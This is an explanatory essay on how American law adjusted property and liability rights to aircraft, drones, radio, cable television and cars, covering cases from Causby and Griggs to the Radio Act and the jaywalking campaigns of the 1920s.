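Thomas Lee Causby and his wife kept about 400 chickens on 2.8 acres near Greensboro, North Carolina. In May 1942 the Army began using the neighbouring airfield, whose runway ended 2,220 feet from their barn. The approach path crossed the farm at 83 feet, which was 67 feet above the house and 18 feet above the tallest tree. Because of the wind, planes used that runway for only about 4 per cent of take-offs and 7 per cent of landings, but some of them were four-engined bombers. Some planes came close enough to blow old leaves off the trees, and their lights lit up the farm at night. Frightened chickens flew into the walls and died, as many as six to ten in a day and about 150 in all. The family slept badly and gave up the chicken business.

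The Causbys could not bring an ordinary damages claim in the Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the government, because the government had not agreed to be sued there for wrongs of that kind. They argued instead that the government had taken their property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation". They asked for $7,035 and won $2,000. Government lawyers appealed because neighbours of hundreds of other military airfields could bring the same claim.

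Justice Douglas wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Causby* (1946) that the old doctrine "has no place in the modern world", since it would expose the operator of every transcontinental flight to countless trespass suits. The Court still ruled for the Causbys on the main question. Douglas reasoned that an owner must control the "immediate reaches" of the air above his land, or he could not put up a building, plant a tree or run a fence. Flights are a taking if they are so low and frequent that they directly and immediately interfere with the use of the land. The government argued that the planes were following an officially approved approach path. Douglas replied that Congress had made public only the air above the minimum safe altitudes, and a glide path at 83 feet was far below them.

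Douglas declined to say where the immediate reaches end. He also sent the case back because the lower court had never described precisely what the government had taken. In *Causby v. United States* (1948), the U.S. Court of Claims found that the government had taken a right to fly between 83 and 365 feet. The upper limit was the height of the tallest tree plus 300 feet, the lowest altitude at which any aircraft could legally fly over any terrain. The government owed nothing for flights above 365 feet because a skyscraper was unlikely on a chicken farm, but the judges added that a site with a real prospect of a tall building would raise a different problem.

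The Army had stopped using the airspace by then, and the final award was $1,435 plus 4 per cent annual interest from June 1942. Air & Space Magazine's *How Much of the Sky Overhead Do You Own?* splits the $1,435 into $1,060 for the land and $375 for the poultry. With interest, the award came to roughly $1,750 by the date of the judgment, a quarter of what the couple had asked for.

Justice Black dissented, joined by Justice Burton. He thought the Causbys had at most an ordinary claim for noise and glare, and that nobody would say a noisy elevated train had "taken" the houses beside it. His main worry was that a constitutional right would stop Congress from working out a better arrangement as aviation grew. The majority was more generous to landowners under flight paths than earlier judges had been to those beside railways. In a case about a Washington railroad, the court had refused compensation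 to neighbours for ordinary noise, vibration and smoke, much as the House of Lords had in the *Hammersmith* case. Douglas distinguished the railroad case because the planes flew directly over the Causbys' land.

Wisconsin's Supreme Court held in 2012 that flights can count as a taking of property only if they pass directly over it, so an owner just outside the flight path may hear nearly the same noise as a neighbor under it and receive no compensation.

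### Who pays at a civilian airport

In 1958 Congress expanded the definition of navigable airspace to include the air needed for safe take-off and landing. Owners near runways kept their claims, so the public's right to fly through that air did not by itself decide those claims.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Allegheny County* (1962) showed that landowners still had some rights to the air above their land. Thomas Griggs lived 3,250 feet from the end of a runway at Pittsburgh's new airport, and the approach slope cleared his chimney by 11.36 feet. Planes taking off passed 30 to 300 feet above the house, sometimes minutes apart, and sounded like a riveting machine. Plaster fell from the ceilings, and the family eventually moved out. A spokesman for the pilots' association admitted that a plane with engine failure would have to crash into the house. No flight had broken any regulation,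 but the Court still found a taking of Griggs's property, which local assessors had valued at $12,690. Congress could declare the air above his house public, but Griggs was still owed compensation.

The airlines making the noise did not have to pay Griggs, but the judges disagreed about whether the county or the federal government should. Douglas chose the county because it had decided where to build the airport and which way the runways should point, and the airport needed the approach path as much as a bridge needs a road leading up to it. Black accepted that *Causby* made this a taking, but argued that the federal government should pay because it controlled the flights and had claimed the airspace, and because the whole country benefited, not just the county.

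Owners near a public airport generally could not stop the flights. The Supreme Court of California upheld a refusal to grant neighbours an injunction against a public airport's operations, as jets were making the noise worse. Landowners could still use the air above their own land. In *General Aviation, Inc. v. Cleveland Elec. Illuminating Co*, a 1971 case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, a private airport failed to stop a neighbour from building a 600-foot smokestack that interfered with landings on three runways.

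### Did one judgment sweep away the old rule?

People who want property law to adapt faster like to cite Douglas's line about the modern world. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who campaigned for looser copyright, did so in a 2005 post about a lawsuit against Google. He wrote that with one sentence, hundreds of years of property law were gone and "the world was a much wealthier place". Michael Heller, who studies how too many owners can block the use of a resource, used the line in a 2008 book to argue that even strong property systems keep adjusting rights.

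The story leaves out that the landowner won, and the dates do not fit it well. Congress had declared a public right of flight twenty years before Douglas wrote. By the time he wrote, 23 states had legislated and several courts had refused to apply the maxim to high flights. One legal scholar wrote that by 1937 nobody seriously advocated reading the maxim literally.

Claeys objects more fundamentally, in *On the Use and Abuse of Overflight Column Doctrine*, that lawyers had never treated the maxim as a rigid rule. Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, quoted it but also listed air among things that remain common to everyone. In 1867 a Pennsylvania judge, in a case about smoke from a flour mill, held that an owner could insist only on the air he needed for his health, comfort and the safety of his property. Judges had separately decided that oil and gas did not simply belong to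 whoever owned the surface. Some states had also excused harmless entries by hunters and straying cattle to encourage useful activities. On this view, judges dealt with aircraft as they had dealt with other awkward resources, by asking which arrangement let most people use them productively.

Claeys acknowledges a stake in the argument, since he defends a theory of property based on productive labour. He thinks the popular story makes property owners' claims look sillier than they are, which makes regulation or damages-only remedies seem inevitable. He also concedes that regulators had to displace state trespass law between 1920 and 1950 to protect airlines from liability. If so, the common law could probably have produced a workable rule eventually, but airlines did not have to wait for it.

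Stuart Banner's history *Who Owns the Sky?*, on which Simoneau draws heavily, gives more weight to lawyers' uncertainty. A group of lawyers held a mock trial and concluded that planes were trespassing. A New Jersey judge painted a warning to pilots on his roof. Some early commentators thought governments would have to use eminent domain to buy flight paths. Claeys agrees that the outcome was uncertain and does not dispute most of Banner's account. They differ mainly over how judges reached their decisions, and Banner is more inclined to see the judges as making policy.

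The evidence favours Claeys on high flights. No court had ever applied the maxim to them, and no court that considered the question in the 1930s let an owner forbid them. The evidence is weaker on low flights, where courts disagreed for sixteen years. Judges' statements that the maxim never meant much are also less useful as historical evidence than they seem, because a judge who admitted that owners had lost something would have had to ask who should pay them. Still, landowners seem to have given up much less than the maxim implied they owned. No one had been earning money from the air at 5,000 feet or had built a house or business expecting to control it.

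### Drones

Most small drones fly below 500 feet, in the layer of air that *Causby* left to the landowner. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airspace, considers navigable airspace for drones to begin at "the blades of grass". In a 2016 case about a family that had mounted a handgun and a flamethrower on drones, a federal judge questioned whether a landowner's rights end as soon as someone sends an object into the air, but did not have to decide.

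The aircraft case *Griggs* suggests that widening the definition of navigable airspace does not by itself remove a landowner's right to compensation. But that right depends on low, frequent flights that interfere with the use of the land. Troy Rule, a law professor, imagines quiet postal drones crossing a garden several times a day at fifty feet. If they disturbed nothing, the government might owe the owner nothing. If a private company flew the drones, he would normally have to rely on state trespass or nuisance law, where *Hinman* would also require proof of harm.

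Lawyers for landowners and lawyers for drone operators disagree about what *Causby* means. Laura Donohue, another law professor, argues that property owners and states control the air next to the land, and that federal power cannot reach the ground without violating their rights. Two practising lawyers, Turner and Baxenberg, reply that *Causby* lets owners claim for harm to the ground but not exclude aircraft from the air. Douglas's opinion gives both sides some support. He wrote of "exclusive control", which sounds like a right to keep aircraft out, but he was deciding a claim for money.

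The Uniform Law Commission considered requiring drone operators to get a landowner's permission to fly below 200 feet. A 2017 Senate bill would have protected reasonable state and local restrictions on drones below that height, and a 2021 Senate bill would have defined the immediate reaches of a property as the first 200 feet above it. Brent Skorup, a technology policy researcher, suggested leasing drone routes above public roads to avoid involving landowners.

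The dispute was still unsettled when Simoneau surveyed it in March 2023. Congress had not enacted either bill, and a federal appeals court had upheld new drone regulations in 2022 without ruling on who owned the low air. A Michigan appeals court had remarked in 2021, without deciding the point, that flying a drone over someone's land without permission could reasonably be expected to be a trespass. In 2024 the state's highest court decided that case on whether a township could use the drone's photographs as evidence, and left the ownership question open.

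## Which older rights survived radio and television?

Composers in the United States have had the right to control public performances of their work since 1897, and that right survived radio. Within a few years of the start of regular broadcasting in 1920, stations were fighting composers and performers over music, and they still pay composers. The singers and musicians on records had no such right when radio arrived, and American AM and FM stations still pay them nothing. Stations also fought each other over frequencies, which nobody had owned before, until Congress made every station give up any claim to own its frequency in 1927.

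### How the government lost control of frequencies

A receiver picks out a station by its frequency. If two stations in the same area transmit on the same frequency, the receiver picks up both, and if their frequencies differ slightly, listeners may hear a whistle. Receivers in the 1920s could not separate stations with close frequencies, so a city had room for only a limited number of stations. Engineers of the time often gave a station's wavelength in metres, which is 300,000 divided by its frequency in kilocycles, so a station at 302.8 metres was at about 990 kilocycles.

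The federal law on radio was the Radio Act of 1912, which Congress had written for ships and wireless telegraph companies. It made unlicensed transmission across state lines a crime. Herbert Hoover, who issued the licences as Secretary of Commerce from 1921, refused a new one to a company that sent wireless telegrams between New York and other cities, because he could not find a wavelength on which it would not interfere with other stations. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (Van Orsdel, 1923), a federal appeals court ruled that Hoover had to issue the licence and could only choose the wavelength that would interfere least.

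Three years later he lost that choice too. His department had licensed Zenith, a radio manufacturer, to broadcast from a Chicago suburb on Thursdays from 10 p.m. to midnight, and only when General Electric's Denver station did not want the time. In December 1925 Zenith moved to another wavelength and broadcast outside its hours, and the government prosecuted. In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation*, Judge Wilkerson (1926) ruled for the company because Congress had written its own regulations into the Act and had given the Secretary no power to add more. Wilkerson also asked what standard Congress had set for dividing time between Zenith and General Electric, and he refused to read an ambiguous statute as creating a crime.

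In July 1926 the acting attorney general, William Donovan, advised Hoover that he could not assign frequencies or limit stations' hours and power. Over the next seven months almost 200 new stations went on the air, and existing ones changed frequency and raised their power as they pleased. In the standard account, given by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, these rulings produced chaos and Congress put it right. Justice Frankfurter wrote in a 1943 Supreme Court opinion, "With everybody on the air, nobody could be heard."

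### The Tribune's claim to 990 kilocycles

The Chicago Tribune asked a state court to protect its radio station, which had used a wavelength of 302.8 metres since December 1925. In 1926 a rival station moved to within 50 kilocycles of it. The Tribune's station had more than 500,000 listeners, according to Moultry in *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc*. In *Oak Leaves* the Tribune argued that it had used the wavelength first, had spent money on the station, and had taught the public where to find it.

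In November 1926 Judge Francis Wilson kept in force a temporary order against the rival. He had no radio precedent, so he borrowed from the law of trade names and the western states' rule that the first person to draw water from a stream has a better claim than later arrivals. He concluded that "priority of time creates a superiority in right".

Three weeks later Congress passed a stopgap resolution. Its text, preserved in the U.S. Code, barred any new or renewed licence unless the applicant first gave up, in writing, any claim against the government to a wavelength. It also limited broadcasting licences to 90 days. The Radio Act of February 1927 replaced the resolution but still required a waiver, now of any claim based on previous use. It also created the Federal Radio Commission, which could license a broadcaster for up to three years if this served the "public interest, convenience, or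 necessity".

Most established stations kept a frequency without paying for it, but they no longer had a right to it. The commission later gave a station in Gary, Indiana, the frequency that two Chicago stations shared, partly because Illinois had more than its quota of broadcasting and Indiana had less. Both Chicago stations had to close. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1933, and the owners received no compensation. The Causbys, by contrast, could later claim compensation for planes flying over their chicken farm because they owned the land underneath.

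### Did radio need licensing?

Coase attacked the standard account in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959). Frankfurter had justified licensing by arguing that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one. Coase replied that almost every valuable resource is scarce, and that prices normally decide who gets it. If nobody owned a piece of land, one person might plant crops on it, another might build a house over them and a third might use the site as a car park. Property rights would prevent that chaos, and they could do the same for radio. If the Tribune had owned 990 kilocycles, a rival with a better use for it could have bought it.

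In 1959 Ronald Coase proposed to the Federal Communications Commission that it sell frequencies, and one commissioner asked if it was all a big joke. Congress authorised frequency auctions in 1993, chiefly for mobile phone and other wireless services.

Coase thought that Congress had misunderstood the problem. Thomas Hazlett, another economist, argued in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (1990) that the people involved understood it well. Before 1926 Hoover's department had mostly respected first use, and buyers paid for a station's frequency as well as its equipment. When RCA bought the New York station WEAF for $1 million in 1926, only about $200,000 of that was for physical property. Hazlett thought the *Oak Leaves* decision was about to turn this custom into law, and Congress moved to stop it. Established broadcasters gained protection from newcomers. They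 opposed widening the broadcast band in 1927, and the new commission did not widen it. Politicians gained influence over companies that had to keep renewing their licences.

Some of the evidence fits this reading. Hoover did not have to give up in 1926, since a higher court had accepted in 1923 that he could choose wavelengths. He had also wanted more power long before the chaos. According to the Radio Service Bulletin (1922), a conference that year resolved that radio was "a public utility" to be controlled by the federal government, and Hoover called the situation "simply intolerable" in an early article for Radio Broadcast magazine.

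But Hoover and his allies may simply have believed in public control. The historians David Moss and Michael Fein argue in *Radio Regulation Revisited* (2003) that members of Congress considered private ownership and rejected it because they feared a few companies would control political debate. First use was also not a neutral starting point, because from January 1922 Hoover's department had barred amateurs from broadcasting music, speeches and news.

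Hazlett's alternative is also hard to judge, because it barely had time to operate. *Oak Leaves* was a temporary order from one county court, which could not have resolved disputes between stations in different states or countries. Zenith, for example, had moved to a wavelength that Hoover had informally left to Canada. Coase is probably right that enforceable rights could have prevented much of the interference, since the worst of it came when stations had neither government assignments nor settled rights. Federal legislation would still have been useful to define those rights, but it could have done so without abolishing them.

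### Composers got paid

Composers had a much stronger position when radio arrived because Congress had given them an exclusive right of public performance in 1897 (Congressional Research Service, *On the Radio*, 2025). No songwriter could check every dance hall, so in 1914 songwriters and publishers formed the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP), which sells a single licence covering all its members' music.

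By the 1920s the right to control public performances of a song covered only performances for profit, and radio stations argued that they made no profit from a song because listeners paid nothing. In *Witmark v. Bamberger* (1923), a Newark department store had broadcast "Mother Machree" on its own station without permission. The judge noted that the store used its programmes to announce itself as one of America's great stores, and ruled that this advertising made the broadcast a performance for profit. In 1924 an Ohio judge accepted a different defence, that musicians in a closed studio were not performing in public, but an appeals court reversed the ruling a year later.

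The Supreme Court extended the right further in *Buck v. Jewell-LaSalle* (1931). A Kansas City hotel relayed radio programmes to loudspeakers in its rooms, including songs from a station that had no ASCAP licence. The Court held that the hotel was itself performing the music. Congress had not amended the law for radio when any of these cases were decided. Judges applied a statute written before broadcasting existed, and composers won because its wording was broad.

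Stations then used their bargaining power to cut ASCAP's fees. In 1939 they founded a rival licensing body, Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI), and when ASCAP asked for higher fees, most stations stopped playing its music on 1 January 1941. They filled the time with BMI's catalogue and songs out of copyright, such as Stephen Foster's "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair". Few listeners seem to have minded. ASCAP had asked the networks for 7.5 per cent of their revenue but settled in October for 2.75 per cent.

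Antitrust law also shrank the composers' right to refuse during that dispute. Under 1941 settlements with the Justice Department, both bodies must license similar users on equal terms, and a federal judge now sets the fee if a body and a user cannot agree. A composer can still license a station directly, or stay out of these bodies and refuse everyone, but most would find that impractical. In practice, most songwriters now have a right to be paid by radio stations rather than a right to refuse them.

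### Performers did not

When records replaced live bands on the air, the musicians who had recorded them tried to claim a similar right. Paul Whiteman, one of the most popular bandleaders, put labels on his records warning against broadcasting them. A New York station bought copies and played them anyway. In *RCA v. Whiteman* (1940) Judge Learned Hand held that whatever right Whiteman and the record company had in the performance ended when they sold the records, and that a label could not bind the buyer. Pennsylvania's highest court had ruled the other way in 1937, for the bandleader Fred Waring, but most broadcasters could safely follow Hand.

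Musicians could still refuse to record, and their union did so from August 1942 until November 1944. The strike ended when the last big record companies agreed to pay into a fund for unemployed players, though stations still paid nothing.

Composers had only needed Congress to leave the law alone, while performers needed a new statute. Between 1926 and 1971, members of Congress introduced at least 19 bills to protect recordings. In 1971, after piracy losses passed $100 million a year, Congress made it illegal to copy recordings, but the law did not cover broadcasting them. An early version of the 1976 Copyright Act included a right for performers, but the bill's sponsors dropped it to save the rest.

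In 1995 Congress gave owners of recordings a right to be paid when their recordings are played, but only for digital transmission, which then had few established companies to object. It exempted over-the-air radio on the ground that airplay promoted records. An internet radio service now pays for each song it plays to each listener, at a base rate of $0.0021 in 2021–2025 for services without subscriptions. If a station plays a song to 10,000 people online, it owes $21 at that rate: $10.50 to the owner of the recording, usually a record company, $9.45 to the featured artist, and $1.05 to backing musicians and singers. It owes the owner and performers nothing if a million people hear the same song on its FM signal.

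Record companies are performers' natural allies in Congress, but for about 60 years the owners of the two largest radio networks, NBC and CBS, also owned major record companies. That probably weakened the demand for a radio royalty, but it cannot explain why Congress has still not acted nearly four decades after those owners sold their labels.

### Piano rolls and cable television

Congress has often settled disputes of this kind with a compulsory licence. The first American one concerned player pianos, which played music from rolls of punched paper. In *White-Smith v. Apollo* (1908), the Supreme Court held that a roll was not a copy of the song because people could not read it as musical notation, so roll makers owed composers nothing. Courts later cited the ruling in cases about computer chips.

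Congress reversed that result a year later but did not give composers full control. The Aeolian Company, a leading manufacturer, had already signed exclusive contracts with many publishers in case composers won, and legislators feared a monopoly. The 1909 Copyright Act let a composer decide whether anyone could record a song, but once one company had permission, any other could make its own version for two cents a copy.

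The two-cent fee lasted until 1978. Consumer prices had risen more than sixfold by then, so composers received about a third of a cent in 1909 money. Inflation eroded the limit on farmers' claims for railway fires in the same way. The fee also acted as a maximum price, since no record company would agree to pay three cents for something it could get for two.

Cable television began as a service for towns where hills blocked the signal. In *Fortnightly v. United Artists* (1968), a company had put up antennas above two West Virginia towns and run cables to homes, carrying stations from as far away as Pittsburgh. United Artists, which owned films that those stations showed, said the company needed its permission. The Supreme Court disagreed because the company was only helping viewers receive a broadcast, and viewers do not perform what they watch. That reasoning was hard to reconcile with the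 hotel case of 1931, which the Court said applied only to its own facts. In *Teleprompter v. CBS* (1974), the Court applied the same reasoning to cable companies that imported stations from hundreds of miles away, sold advertising and made some programmes of their own.

The 1976 Copyright Act required cable companies to pay for distant programmes, but it gave them a compulsory licence. A House committee explained that it would be "impractical and unduly burdensome" for every cable company to negotiate with every copyright owner. A cable company relays whatever a distant station shows, so without the licence it would need consent from owners it could not identify in advance, any of whom could hold out. This resembles the problem of the railway and the 50 farms, whereas in 1909 Congress had mainly worried about one company buying up all the permissions.

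The fees were modest. Under the original rates, a large system paid 0.675 per cent of its receipts for the first distant independent station it carried and 0.425 per cent for the second. A system with receipts of $1 million in six months owed $11,000 for the two. The cable industry had already won in court, but it wanted federal regulators to relax their limits on carrying distant stations, so in 1971 it agreed to support copyright legislation in a deal that included looser limits. The Act also defined public performance broadly enough to include relaying a broadcast, and in 2014 the Supreme Court relied on that wording against Aereo, which streamed broadcast television over the internet.

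The U.S. Copyright Office still opposes new compulsory licences except where the market cannot work, but the main proposal to pay performers for radio play would create another compulsory licence.

### The performers' bill in 2026

The American Music Fairness Act would end the exemption for AM and FM radio. Stations could play any record without asking permission, and the Copyright Royalty Judges, who already set the rates for internet radio, would set the fee. According to The Trichordist's *The American Music Fairness Act* (2026), a post on a blog that campaigns for artists, small stations would pay reduced fees of $10 a year if their annual revenue was less than $100,000, and $500 for most others under $1.5 million, as long as they did not belong to a larger group.

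As of 8 September 2026, the bill had six Senate sponsors, and neither chamber's committee had sent it to the full chamber. It dies if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved a similar bill in 2009, and the House Judiciary Committee approved the Recording Academy's preferred bill by voice vote in 2022, but neither reached the floor.

Broadcasters have much more support. In December 2025 a non-binding resolution against any new royalty had 225 cosponsors in the House, more than half its members, while the performers' bill had 11. Stations argue that airplay is free advertising, that a royalty would cripple local news, and that it would come on top of what they already pay composers. Those payments now go to four licensing bodies, according to Oxenford (2025) in *Congressional Hearing on American Music Fairness Act Proposing New Music Royalty*.

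The argument that airplay promotes records has some force, because for decades record companies secretly paid stations and disc jockeys to play their songs. But those payments show only that companies competed for airtime, and a music station would still have little to broadcast without records. The bill lets the judges consider radio's promotional value when they set the fee. The warning about radio news looks weaker. The Congressional Research Service calls the evidence on radio's importance as a news source inconclusive, and radio stations employed about 1,800 of the country's 49,300 news analysts, reporters and journalists in 2024.

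Pressure is also coming from abroad, where the European Commission wants to let member states stop paying American performers for radio play because American stations pay no performers. Houghton (2026) reports in *US Coalition Fights to Save $300M in EU Music Royalties* that this could cost American artists and record companies up to $300 million a year.

Broadcasters want Congress to require an AM radio in every new car, and ArtistDirect's *Broadcasters Push AM Radio in Cars While Fighting New Royalty Bill* (2026) reports 370 cosponsors for that proposal. Supporters of the royalty have tried to link the two bills, which might lead to a bargain like the one cable companies accepted. In July 2026 Curtis Le Geyt, the broadcasters' chief lobbyist, said the idea was getting little support and that there had been "no movement" on the royalty.

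## How did cars change the law of the street?

Pedestrians relied on a common law rule that everyone, on foot or driving, had an equal right to every part of the road. Unlike the Causbys or a songwriter, they had no property that a new technology could take. During the 1920s American cities reduced pedestrians' right to a right of way at crossings, and nobody compensated them. Over roughly the same period, courts and legislatures made car owners and manufacturers pay for more of the harm cars caused.

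### Sharing the road

*Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) describes the city street of 1910 as a public space shared by streetcars, horse-drawn carts, vendors, pedestrians and children at play. Most people, including many motorists, thought anyone who drove faster than a horse was responsible for the consequences. State legislatures largely agreed. In 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was 10 miles per hour. Like Britain's earlier Red Flag Acts, such limits kept new vehicles to the pace of older ones.

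Judges mostly sided with pedestrians. In 1913 a Chicago judge ruled that the city's streets did not belong "to the automobilists", and in the 1920s an Illinois court struck down a local rule that made pedestrians cross at right angles or on crosswalks. A safety expert complained in 1923 that the average juror made the car owner pay, regardless of who had caused the accident.

But police could hardly enforce the speed limits, and deaths kept rising. Norton says in *The Modern Moloch*, an episode of the podcast 99% Invisible, that cars were killing 17,000 to 18,000 Americans a year by 1923. He puts the toll for 1920 to 1929 at more than 210,000, three or four times that of the previous decade. About three-quarters of the people killed in city traffic were pedestrians, and according to the podcast, half of those pedestrians were children under 16. Cities held "safety weeks" with parade floats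 that showed cars as demons, and bereaved parents dedicated monuments to their children.

### The Cincinnati vote

Some people wanted cities to require governors, devices that stop an engine from driving a car above a set speed. In a survey of police chiefs during the 1920s, 318 supported such a requirement and 161 did not. In Cincinnati, 42,000 people signed petitions in 1923 for an ordinance requiring every car to have a governor that shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour.

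The local car trade organised a large, well-funded campaign against the ordinance, and in November voters rejected it by seven to one. If all 42,000 signers had voted for it, that margin would have required 294,000 votes against it in a city of about 400,000 people, including children. Many signers must therefore have stayed at home or changed their minds. The campaign probably explains some of this, but it seems unlikely that advertising alone produced such a margin. Voters who were angry about speeding may still have objected to a device in every car, including their own or the one they hoped to buy.

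The vote frightened the industry even though the industry won. A car limited to 25 miles per hour would have lost much of its advantage over the alternatives, and other cities might have tried the same thing. Norton argues that the Cincinnati vote, more than any other event, convinced carmakers, dealers and motoring clubs that they had to change people's minds about what streets were for.

### "Jaywalkers"

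Motorists already had a useful word, "jaywalker." A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone too unsophisticated to walk properly in a city. Norton's earliest examples date from 1909. In 1915 the *New York Times* called it "a truly shocking name" when New York's police commissioner applied it to people who crossed in the middle of a block.

Safety campaigns spread the word "jaywalker". In Syracuse in 1913, a man dressed as Santa Claus used a megaphone to denounce careless pedestrians as jaywalkers. In 1921, Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids, Michigan, handed out cards telling people that cutting corners had been acceptable in the days of horses but was now dangerous. In a New York safety parade, a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped a clown from behind. Critics responded with "jay driver", but had little success popularising it. The American Automobile Association held a contest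 for an insult for bad motorists, but the winning entry, "flivverboob", did not catch on.

The industry also tried to change how newspapers reported accidents. In 1924 the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented the big manufacturers except Ford, began supplying newspapers with blank accident forms. It analysed the completed forms and sent the papers its conclusions. George Graham, one of its leaders, had announced before any forms came back that pedestrians were to blame in most cases. By November a New York traffic magistrate, Bruce Cobb, noticed that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents. He suspected the car industry of trying to hide its own faults and "abridge the now existing legal rights" of pedestrians. The timing fits his suspicion, though Norton admits that for some papers he cannot prove that car advertisers influenced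 the coverage, and that readers in Los Angeles may simply have liked cars.

### From Los Angeles to a national model

Kansas City already had a rule against jaywalking in 1912, according to ITS International's *Walk dont walk actually just dont walk*. But when police there tried to keep pedestrians out of the roadway, some women hit the officers with parasols, and the police relaxed enforcement. Cities also painted crosswalks, but most people ignored them.

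Los Angeles was more successful. Its Traffic Commission, a private coalition led by a regional sales manager for the carmaker Studebaker, hired Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, to draft an ordinance. McClintock told the press that the old rule of equal rights "must give way before the requirements of modern transportation". From January 1925, pedestrians downtown had to use crosswalks and obey traffic signals. Where there were no signals, they could stop traffic by raising a hand.

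The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while it publicised the rules, partly through nightly talks on every radio station in the city. Police then blew whistles at offenders instead of arresting them, so that bystanders would laugh. This also kept cases out of court, where judges might have found that the old common law protected the pedestrians. Pedestrians' right to stop traffic with a hand signal was nearly useless at first. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that nobody was hurt because no pedestrian believed the cars would stop.

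The Los Angeles ordinance spread through the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety, which Herbert Hoover convened in 1924. By 1929 more than 60 California cities had copied its rules, according to the newspaper report *City Traffic*, which found that the conference's model ordinance closely resembled them. The carmakers' trade body, the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, endorsed the model in September 1928 in *25 High Points of the Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance*, which urged every city to adopt it. The conference's sponsors also included streetcar companies, railways, insurers and the National Safety Council, but none represented only pedestrians.

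Under the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance* (1930), drivers had to give way to anyone on a crosswalk that had no signal or police officer. The extension of the pavement across a junction counted as a crosswalk even if nobody had painted one. Pedestrians could cross elsewhere if they gave way to cars, and drivers still had to take care not to hit them. A ban on crossing between signals, or against a red light, was optional, for cities where public opinion would support it. These rules were milder than a popular account suggests. Longreads' *The year that cars took the roads away from pedestrians* (2014) says the ordinance officially deprived pedestrians of the streets for the first time.

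In *The Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance* (November 1928), Stark, the secretary of the drafting committee, presents the ordinance's pedestrian rules as a bargain. Pedestrians got priority at crossings, where they would no longer have to "jump, sidestep or sprint", in return for limits elsewhere. They did need protection, since by Stark's figures they accounted for two-thirds of the deaths on American roads. But they already had an equal right to the whole street, so much of what they received was not new.

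The new rules also affected lawsuits. A pedestrian who failed to give way in the middle of a block had broken a traffic rule, and the driver could use that as evidence that the pedestrian was careless. Under the doctrine of contributory negligence, which had defeated many claims against railroads, a careless pedestrian might recover nothing even if the driver was careless too. Many states made an exception if the driver had a clear last chance to avoid the collision.

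### Drivers, owners and insurers

Courts could have made drivers strictly liable, as the law already made keepers of dangerous animals. A lawyer in Georgia argued for this in *Lewis v. Amorous* (1907), but the state's Court of Appeals replied that people should fear "the ferocity of those who drive them", not the ferocity of the cars. Courts elsewhere generally agreed that a car was not dangerous in itself, and kept the negligence standard they already applied to railroads. Florida's Supreme Court disagreed in 1920 and classed the car as a dangerous instrument, but only to make owners liable for the people they let drive. The victim still had to prove that the driver had been careless.

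Many drivers had borrowed the car and could not pay damages. An owner was ordinarily liable for an employee driving on business but not for a friend or a grown-up son. Judges in some states also held the head of a household responsible when relatives used the family car. New York went further in 1924 and made owners liable by statute for the negligence of anyone who drove with their permission. In *Young v. Masci* (1933), the U.S. Supreme Court let New York apply this rule to a New Jersey man who had lent his car in New Jersey to someone who then injured a person in New York.

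Even a car's owner might be unable to pay for an accident. Connecticut passed a law in 1925 that required some drivers to prove they could pay for future accidents, but usually only after they had had one, so it did not help the victims of that first accident. Massachusetts instead required every owner to buy insurance before registering a car, starting on 1 January 1927. The policy had to cover $5,000 for one injured person and $10,000 for one accident. Insurers opposed such laws, and no other state required all owners to have insurance until New York did in the 1950s. Britain made insurance compulsory in 1930.

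Inflation reduced the value of the fixed sum, as it did with the Railway Fires Act and the two-cent fee for recording a song. The $5,000 required in 1927 equals roughly $90,000 today, but Massachusetts now requires only $25,000 of insurance for each injured person.

Insurance also created a new risk of collusion. If a driver's insurer would pay, an injured friend had a reason to sue and the driver had a reason to admit fault. In 1927 Connecticut and Iowa passed the first guest statutes, under which passengers who had not paid for the ride could sue the driver only for something worse than ordinary negligence, such as recklessness. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld Connecticut's version in *Silver v. Silver* (1929), and around thirty states eventually had similar laws. Supporters also argued that it was ungrateful to accept a free ride and then sue. But the statutes barred honest claims along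 with collusive ones. A taxi passenger could recover for the driver's carelessness, while a friend with the same injuries in a private car could not. California's Supreme Court found that distinction irrational in 1973, and most of the other states have since abandoned their guest statutes.

Gifford argues that the liability rule for a technology depends on four things: how often it injures people, how badly, how hard it is to prove a claim, and how useful the technology is. Cars injured enough people to make some states adopt no-fault schemes, in which an injured person's own insurer pays some losses without anyone having to prove negligence. Massachusetts was first, in 1970. Elsewhere, insurers settled routine claims by rules of thumb and often paid where a strict reading of negligence law might not have required it.

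### Suing the manufacturer

Before 1916 a person injured by a defective car could rarely sue its maker. English judges had held in 1842 that the driver of a broken mail coach could not sue the contractor responsible for maintaining it, because the contract was with the Postmaster General. American courts applied the same reasoning to manufacturers, with exceptions for things like poison. Since carmakers sold to dealers, even the person who bought the car usually had no contract with the manufacturer.

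Donald MacPherson was thrown from his Buick when the spokes of one wheel crumbled and the car collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it properly. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court ruled that a manufacturer had to take reasonable care if careless work would make its product dangerous and it knew that people other than the buyer would use it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that precedents from the days of the stagecoach did not fit modern travel. McClintock would soon use much the same argument against pedestrians, whereas Cardozo used it against the car industry.

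Courts in other states gradually adopted the rule, although Massachusetts did not do so until 1946. The rule did not make carmakers strictly liable, since MacPherson had to show that a reasonable inspection would have found the fault, and it did little about dangerous designs. Pearl (2020), in *Hands Off the Wheel*, notes that early cars had many serious defects, but that people tended to blame the user because it was hard to say how a car should be designed. Until the late 1960s, around the time of the first federal safety standards for cars, courts usually refused to hold manufacturers liable for designs that made a crash more harmful but did not cause it.

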